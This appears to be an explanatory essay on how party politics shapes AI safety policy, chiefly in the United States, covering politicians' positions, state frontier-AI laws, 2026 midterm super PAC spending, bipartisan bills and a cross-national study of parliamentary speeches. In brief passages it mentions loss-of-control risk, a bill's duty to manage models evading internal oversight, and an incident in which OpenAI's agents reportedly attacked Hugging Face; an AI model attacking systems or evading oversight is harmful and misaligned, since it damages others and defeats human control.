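# How party politics shapes AI safety in the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries

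## What the parties disagree about, and how their political systems differ

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. As a political issue, it mostly concerns frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) and the few companies that build it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some researchers expect these companies to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They worry about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is the main reason they think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its own future.

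Until 2023, mostly specialists worried about this. That year hundreds of AI experts signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that the danger should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or higher. The subject reached senior American politicians in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Within about a week the US president, vice president, members of Congress and the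 European Commission had all taken public positions.

### Risk, rules and distrust

A politician described as worried about AI may hold any of three positions, and can hold one without the others. The first is risk belief, the view that AI poses an existential risk. It requires only thinking the chance of disaster is high enough for a government to act on, not being confident that disaster is coming. The second is support for binding rules on AI companies, backed by legal penalties, as opposed to voluntary promises or publicly funded research. The third is distrust of the technology industry's motives, competence or power.

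Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, believed in the risk but not the rest. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely and read out the experts' statement on extinction. But he put loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it, so he is a believer only in the modest sense above. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead of rules, he offered a state institute to test new models. He said the companies should not mark their own homework, but he also described them as partners who had trusted Britain with privileged access to their models, and he built his policy on their cooperation.

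JD Vance, the Republican vice president of the United States, expresses distrust more strongly than the other two positions, though he may not have a settled doctrine. When the heads of frontier companies asked for regulation in September 2026, he said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, he said that AI taking over nuclear weapons and killing people was "just not gonna happen", according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He thought careless developers could instead build products that hurt people. HeMfavoured competition, existing product liability law and better cyber defence, and warned against "a massive new regulatory regime". But IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he had also asked Congress and the White House to agree on rules that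 address risks while keeping the country ahead of China.

Support for rules alone is harder to find. The closest example is probably Thierry Breton, the European commissioner who presented the first draft of the EU's AI Act with his colleague Margrethe Vestager in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set binding requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants. Breton and Vestager argued for it on grounds of safety and fundamental rights, and because they thought people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. Their case did not include the risk of human extinction. Breton is an imperfect example because he had run a large IT company, wanted more European AI, and was also pressing the big American platforms hard on other matters.

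Donald Trump is even harder to place. When asked about human extinction, he said he had no concerns and that his worry was losing to China, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. He acknowledged a need for some regulation, but PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no specifics, so his acknowledgment is weak evidence that he supports rules. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

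Distrust of the companies is the least useful of the three positions for predicting what policy someone will want. Vance suspects the companies of seeking rules that suit them, so he is reluctant to regulate. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, suspects much the same, but in the group's *Statement* (2026) she demands strict regulation, written without deference to the industry. She also allows that unregulated AI may threaten humanity itself, which puts her in all three camps. The journalists Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, write from the left and distrust the companies at least as much, but they call the extinction alarm "mass panic" and would rather enforce existing laws. They suspect that the call for a slowdown has more to do with the companies' heavy spending than with safety.

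### Existential risk and present harms

Politicians who do want rules are often thinking of what campaigners call present harms, rather than extinction. Software that ranks job applicants or borrowers can discriminate, employers replace workers with AI, and people use it to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

The common labels for the two kinds of concern, "near-term" and "long-term", are misleading. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, and that failures of control could do significant harm within a decade. A better way to distinguish the concerns is by whether people stay in charge. When a biased program rejects a job applicant, the employer who chose to use it can switch it off, and a court can order compensation. Existential risk concerns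 systems that nobody can switch off, where there may be no later chance to learn from the mistake. Some dangers fall in between, including the one Vance takes most seriously, hackers using frontier models to break into computer systems.

Campaigners on the two sides fell out publicly in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but it angered many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias and surveillance. They thought it gave speculative dangers priority over damage the industry was already doing. Some critics also accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Joanna Bryson called a separate statement, from the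 Center for AI Safety, "openly regulatory interference".

Safety researchers and ethics researchers disagree partly about facts. Safety researchers tend to think that companies will eventually be able to build autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this is negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues think this may be the root of the dispute, because judgments about urgency, money and even good faith follow from it. They also find that the groups differ in values, with safety researchers inclined to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers inclined to first help those who are worst off now.

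The remaining part is about scarce resources. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the "distraction argument" that concentrating on improbable catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mainly on marginalised communities. For example, on the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that Sunak's claim not to know enough to legislate overlooked years of research into AI's social and ethical risks. Sunak's claim is plausible for superintelligence but much weaker for hiring software.

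Talk of extinction does not appear to crowd out individuals' other concerns about AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who encountered existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). This is reassuring about voters, but an experiment on individual attitudes can't show whether the same holds for parties, which have to decide how to use limited legislative time and ministry budgets.

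A related suspicion is that talk of existential risk serves AI companies by making their products sound powerful. On this view, it may also win them rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or draw regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Alexander replies that experts with no company ties are just as alarmed, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This seems to be no answer to critics who repeat the charge, but it greatly weakens the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. It does less to rebut the complaint that Bristow and colleagues describe, which concerns the warnings' effects, because even a sincere warning can help the firm whose chief executive gives it.

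By 2026 many of the same campaigners were working together. They had always shared some ground, since both groups think companies neglect their responsibilities and back many of the same policies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Its list of endorsers (2026) includes a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, and Pause AI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign on existential risk. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, shows how such a coalition can hold together. The article leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but it objects to private companies having so much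 power over the future.

In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered Coxon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn for one event, as Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Another speaker, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, said that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. People with different priorities can easily sign a statement of principles together, but Congress makes laws through trades like the one she rejected, and those trades can revive the old competition among the allies.

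### The question for each country

Most countries have some politicians who want the state to restrain AI companies and others who want it to stand back or speed up AI development. Either side could take up existential risk. Those who want rules can use it as another reason for them, while those who don't can still use it to justify research money, government testing and international summits, as Sunak did. The question is therefore which side takes up existential risk in each country, and why.

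This question is narrower than asking which party is more worried about AI, since a party may be worried mainly about jobs. The answer also isn't obvious. In the United States, support for AI rules has become mainly Democratic, while in Britain a Conservative government took up the risk first. Bristow and colleagues, in a September 2024 revision of their paper, still found believers and sceptics on both left and right. FAI's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, described AI policy as polarising between "safetyists" and "accelerationists", who want faster development with little regulation. This division is among people who follow AI closely. Party sorting is a further step, in which supporters of a position gather in one party and its opponents in another.

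### How the systems make laws

The United States has a presidential system, in which voters elect the president and Congress separately and each can block the other. A bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes in practice. The president can then veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A party that promises AI rules and wins an election can therefore still fail to enact them.

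Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and India have parliamentary systems, in which voters elect a legislature and the government must keep the support of its main chamber. South Korea elects its president separately from its legislature. In China the Communist Party governs without competitive elections, so any disagreement over AI takes place inside the party and the state.

Party discipline, the degree to which legislators vote as their leaders ask, is strong in Britain, so a prime minister with a majority can pass most bills. One leader's interest in existential risk can therefore become national policy before the party has formed a view. A backbencher, a member of Parliament who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson, can seldom pass a bill without the government's help. American leaders have less control over their members, partly because voters choose each party's candidates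 in primary elections, whereas British parties choose their own. A single issue can also decide a politician's career in a primary, before the general election. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, lost a 2026 congressional primary that centred on AI safety.

Two parties hold nearly all the seats in the US Congress, so a voter who dislikes one party's position on AI has only one realistic alternative. Multi-party systems, common in Europe, usually produce coalitions, and a small party can make an AI policy a condition of joining a government. Britain is between the two, with several parties in Parliament but usually one in government.

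Federalism divides lawmaking between a national government and states or provinces. The United States, Canada, Australia, India and Germany are federations. When Congress does nothing, an American state can act alone, as California did in 2025 with a law on transparency for frontier AI. Congress can respond with preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

The European Union makes laws through three bodies. The European Commission, with one member from each country, proposes them. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can amend a proposal, and for most laws both must accept the same text. Approval in the Council normally takes the votes of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Members of the Parliament sit in groups that bring together parties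 from different countries with roughly the same ideology, such as greens or conservatives. No single party governs, and negotiators assemble a majority for each law. The Commission's call for global AI rules in September 2026 therefore did not bind the Parliament or the national governments.

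## How AI safety became a party issue in the United States

### Mixed coalitions in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a politician's party was a poor guide to their view of frontier AI. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, ran a series of closed forums on AI with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Neither effort produced a law on frontier AI.

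In October 2023 President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that the next president can cancel. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of their safety tests. Much of the rest of the order dealt with present harms such as discrimination and fraud.

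Vice President Kamala Harris linked the two kinds of concern in a speech in London two days later. She called existential threats "profound", then turned to harms already under way that "to many people, also feel existential". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the speech as an implicit counterpoint to Sunak's AI safety summit, which concentrated on existential risk. Putting everything in one order probably made the order easier for Republicans to dislike. Their 2024 platform promised to repeal it on the grounds that it held back innovation and forced left-wing ideas on developers. These objections were at least as much to the order's social aims as to its reporting rule, so they are weak evidence of what Republicans thought about existential risk.

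California's Democrats were meanwhile divided over SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required them to adopt a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Elon Musk, who was already backing Trump for president, supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it. The legislature passed it, but the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered large models even when their use was harmless, and missed smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

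### The fight over state laws

Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office in January 2025. Since Congress had passed nothing to replace it, the states became the main source of rules. Their lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Many in the industry said they could not comply with fifty sets of rules and asked the federal government to preempt state laws.

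House Republicans wrote a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House by a single vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with him, then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

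The moratorium's defeat shows that a large group of Republicans was unwilling to give up state power for the industry's sake. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders against the moratorium. By the time of the vote, its supporters knew they had lost, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the 99 senators did not all want AI rules, or even all want states to write them.

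Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has co-written the most prominent House bills on frontier AI. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she says the White House tried to put the same ban into a defence bill and, when that failed too, ordered the Justice Department to go after states with their own AI protections. Trump's order, signed in December 2025, set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes the order as a cheque written by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, which his allies would have to cash in 2026.

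As of December 2026, the federal government studies the dangers of AI, but companies cooperate only if they want to, which is close to Sunak's position in 2023. In March, the White House published a framework for national legislation, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as focused on preempting state laws. In June, Trump signed another order, under which federal agencies review new frontier models if the companies volunteer them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

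Democrats had gone much further by then. Abdul El-Sayed, their Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and described AI as "the existential crisis of our time". According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), he also wanted a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. No Democrat with a serious chance of winning a Senate seat had campaigned on anything similar in 2024.

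### Why the parties moved apart

A president can pull his party towards his position without persuading anyone. If he is likely to veto a bill, his allies have little reason to spend time on it, and a member who defies him risks facing a primary challenger he has endorsed. In the House, the majority party's leaders also decide which bills get a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, the House took up a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity. The delay would fit with Republican leaders wanting to avoid a quarrel with Trump, although Congress often leaves many bills unfinished before an election.

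Trump had enough influence to keep federal AI rules from reaching a floor vote, but he failed twice to get a ban on state AI rules through a Congress his own party controlled. It is much easier for a president to stop his party from acting than to make it pass something its governors oppose.

The other party also has a reason to take up whatever the president rejects. Newsom is the obvious example. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which makes frontier developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Between the two decisions, Trump repealed Biden's order and the House voted to block state AI laws. But SB 53 is also considerably milder than SB 1047 and drew on the advice of experts Newsom had appointed, so he might have signed it under any president.

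The disagreement between politicians then became a conflict over actual laws as state legislatures passed them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York passed its own, the RAISE Act, and Illinois became the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Trahan. Democrats control the government in all three states, so anyone who opposes state frontier AI laws, for whatever reason, is in practice opposing Democratic laws.

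Republican states have AI laws too, mostly on other subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, which gives their politicians a reason to resist preemption. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has defended his state's right to pass its own AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes Trump's December order as a challenge to the will of voters "from California to South Dakota".

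Donors got involved last. In August 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which raised a huge fund in 2024 and spent it supporting friendly candidates in both parties and opposing hostile ones. Public First, a network with backing from Anthropic, appeared a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

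Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the Democrat who won did not share the network's views. There may no longer be serious candidates who share those views in heavily Democratic districts.

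No equally expensive Republican primary has tested donors' influence, so it is harder to say whether donors have pushed Republicans away from AI rules or supported Republicans who already opposed them.

### Factions inside the parties

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) divides the people who shape American AI politics into six groups, none of which is simply a party. The group she calls the Tech Right includes Sacks and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its members believe that AI will bring abundance, and that regulation entrenches large incumbents and helps China. They want one federal law to replace state laws.

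The populist wing of Trump's movement distrusts the same people. Hawley and Bannon are its best-known voices on AI, and its strength arguably comes mainly from Republican voters who oppose data centers in their own towns. Gage found no super PAC money behind this group, but its ideas do appear in Republican campaigns. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers.

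A smaller number of Republicans care mainly about writing workable law. Jay Obernolte, a California representative and Trahan's partner on several bills, fits the group Gage calls Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future still spent $200,000 supporting him, which Hashim and Irwin take as a sign of how far it had moved away from its original mission.

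Democrats are divided along different lines. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes a progressive camp, led by Bernie Sanders, that wants moratoriums, protection for workers and new taxes. Business-friendly Democrats prefer softer versions of the same policies. They would ask data center owners to share benefits with the local community instead of stopping construction, as Sanders would, and they would slow the development of advanced AI rather than ban it, as he might. Other Democrats would begin with measures that most people accept, such as national disclosure rules copied from California and New York. Another group, close to the safety organisations, prioritises independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports to rivals.

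The AI industry has courted Democrats from the start. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and one of its early donors was Ron Conway, a major giver to the party. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes Democrats as caught between colleagues who favour light regulation and a public uneasy about the technology. Dave Vorland, a former Biden official who now works with the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group, makes the case for staying friendly with the industry. According to Saunders's *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Vorland argues that hostility to technology companies cost the party both working-class voters and young men who are comfortable with technology. He made this argument before the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats campaigned against the industry more than ever and won easily. Their victory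 doesn't refute him, since they might have won by more with a different message, but it will make it harder to persuade Democrats to follow his advice for a while.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term, were the first in which AI money played a large part. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, using federal filings compiled by Transformer, a news site on AI policy. Of that, groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million and the Tech Right spent $27.9 million. Stan cites another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, that counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so the total depends somewhat on which groups and payments a tracker includes.

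These groups differ in who funds them and in whether they mostly promote or attack candidates. The table draws on Gage and on White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Network | Who is behind it | What it wants | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts; won mainly in safe seats |
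| Alliance for a Better Future | Conservative allies of Leading the Future | Republican candidates who favour AI | Its Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas lost |
| Public First | Anthropic, its staff and its chief executive | Binding rules for frontier companies, with support from both parties | Its four leading Democrats won; four of its five leading Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | Stronger regulation, and to make AI money toxic | All five candidates it opposed lost |
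| Tomorrow Together | Former Democratic campaign staff | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two other losses, in House races in Montana and North Carolina, but White's figures show that the North Carolina money went to the Republican's primary campaign, which she won.

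The network was already losing donors' support before the vote. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations between July and September, that Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested, and that Conway's spokesman said he regretted having contributed. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent. Employees rarely limit campaign donations in this way, and other industries that copied Fairshake may not face similar pressure.

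Most of the AI money went to races that offer little evidence of how voters feel. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores's race. A week before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Curi adds that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI. A voter could easily have seen one without knowing that AI companies or their critics had paid for it.

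### Why the Democratic wave makes the results hard to read

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the vote, that they might end up with 56 of 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of 435 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. Any group that opposes Republicans will have an impressive record of wins in a year like that.

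This applies most clearly to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which between them opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. That total counts Jon Husted in Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans. Husted's race also involved many other issues, and he lost even though the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on his side. Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, is the only target whose defeat the national swing cannot explain, and one race is weak evidence.

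Public First offers a better comparison, because it backed candidates of both parties for the same reason. Its leading Democrats all won and its Republicans mostly lost. If support for AI rules had been worth many votes, more of the Republicans would probably have won. The seats weren't matched, though, and Wiener's seat in San Francisco was going to a Democrat in any case. In Florida's 25th district, the networks reversed their usual roles, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI network supported the candidate.

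By contrast, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to the party's use of anxiety about AI and technology. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

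What voters told pollsters is consistent with both readings. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). In pre-election polls, very few put AI first. AI was probably part of a larger complaint about electricity bills, jobs and the influence of the rich. A campaign can benefit from that complaint even if none of its voters have thought about losing control of AI.

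Local votes on data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models, are clearer evidence because ballot measures have no party label. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump had won three times. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks.

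Results this lopsided would be hard to get from Democrats alone, although activists put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. But the measures concern power, land and taxes, and a person can vote against a data center because of the noise without having an opinion about superintelligence. The measures may still affect the companies greatly. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity.

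Whatever caused the wave, it divided the parties in Congress more clearly on AI safety. Public First had hoped to build support in both parties. It helped to elect several Democrats who care about AI safety, but most of the Republicans it had chosen as partners will not be in Congress in January. An issue can become associated with one party because that party's members change their minds, but also because the issue's supporters in the other party lose their elections.

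### The bipartisan bills

Some Republicans still support AI safety legislation, and a number of bills have sponsors from both parties. Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, which has not become law, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, and would fine those that don't at least $1 million a day. It is quite a remarkable proposal from a conservative Republican like Hawley, since it would require more of companies than California's law does.

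Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. According to Roll Call, its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to say how they manage the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

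In exchange, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the national version.

The strongest objections came from her own side. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but even he thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

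On 23 July, Obernolte tried again by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. It would require transparency, independent audits and reports of dangerous incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so the argument over preemption continued.

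That argument may have no solution that both parties can accept, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* explains. Everyone agrees that a preemption law would need exceptions, for example for child safety, but Democrats will ask for more of them, and each extra exception is likely to lose Republican votes. Even if many legislators support the safety rules, they may never find a version of the whole package that can pass.

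In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked House leaders to bring AI bills forward urgently (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In their letter, they described the incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

The bills and the letter show that some Republicans also take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that this concern is widespread in the party, because sponsoring a bill takes little commitment and three signatures represent a tiny share of House Republicans. The full House has not yet voted on rules for frontier AI, so nobody knows how many Republicans would vote for them. Most of the demand in Congress for binding rules now comes from Democrats, though a few Republicans share it. The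 parties' leaders disagree most sharply over whether states may act in the meantime.

### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Hashim expects them to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within a few months. The new bill would set strict safety standards, override fewer state laws, and require developers to have their most powerful models tested and approved. Trahan is already rewriting her bill in this direction. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and let the government order a developer to pause a model if the developer has not dealt with a catastrophic risk.

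With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. This looks achievable, since Republicans who have just lost badly would have less reason to fear Trump. Trump's signature would be harder to get. Even if Democrats won as many seats as Hashim's highest estimate, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim admits that nothing about Trump is certain, but thinks he might sign because he hates losing and because AI companies are softening their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

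Democrats may not agree on what to send him. Their large majority includes moderates from Kansas and progressives from Michigan, and a party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." They also have limited time. Leicht argued well before the vote that the best chance for AI legislation would come right after the midterms and end when the next primaries began. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

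Large majorities also reduce the need for compromise, which could make the parties' positions more distinct. If Democrats write a bill with only a few Republicans and Trump vetoes it, every member of Congress may have to cast a recorded vote on frontier AI, and most would probably follow their party. If he signs it, Republicans who want AI rules will be able to cite his support.

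## What party ideology predicts across 33 parliaments

American politicians may have divided over AI for reasons specific to the United States, such as Trump's influence over his party and the fight over state laws. A simpler explanation is that left-wing parties are usually more willing than right-wing ones to regulate business, including AI companies. If ideology alone produced the American split, most democracies should have the same split, and Sunak's interest in existential risk was an exception.

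The broadest evidence comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which compares what parties in 33 national parliaments said about AI and work. It groups parties that share an ideology across countries into seven "party families": the radical left, greens, social democrats, liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right. Liberals here are liberal in the European sense, favouring free markets as well as personal freedom. Christian democrats are centre-right parties with religious roots, such as Germany's CDU.

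### How the study worked

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, leaving out procedural remarks. Where a parliament has two chambers, they used the lower one. Their sample includes the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and India, but not South Korea, China or the European Parliament.

They searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in each country's languages, which produced 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any they had missed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work, whether through layoffs, wages, surveillance of staff or productivity.

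For each of these speeches, the model recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to work or an opportunity. It also recorded what the speaker wanted done, using four categories:

- Enablement and investment, such as public money for infrastructure or help for firms that adopt AI.
- Regulation and restriction, which runs from workplace safeguards to moratoriums and robot taxes.
- Training, including retraining for workers and AI lessons in schools.
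- Compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income.

The model classified each speech in its original language, without information about the speaker's party. It could record both threat and opportunity in the same speech, and up to two responses, so a party family's percentages can add up to more than 100.

Chueri and Törnberg checked the model's labels against those of two human coders. The lead coder labelled 538 speeches, and the model agreed with 97.8% of the decisions about whether a speech concerned AI and work. The second coder labelled 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8%. On the harder task of identifying threats, opportunities and responses, the model scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. This accuracy is good enough to compare large groups of speeches, but mistakes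 could matter more for a rare category like compensation.

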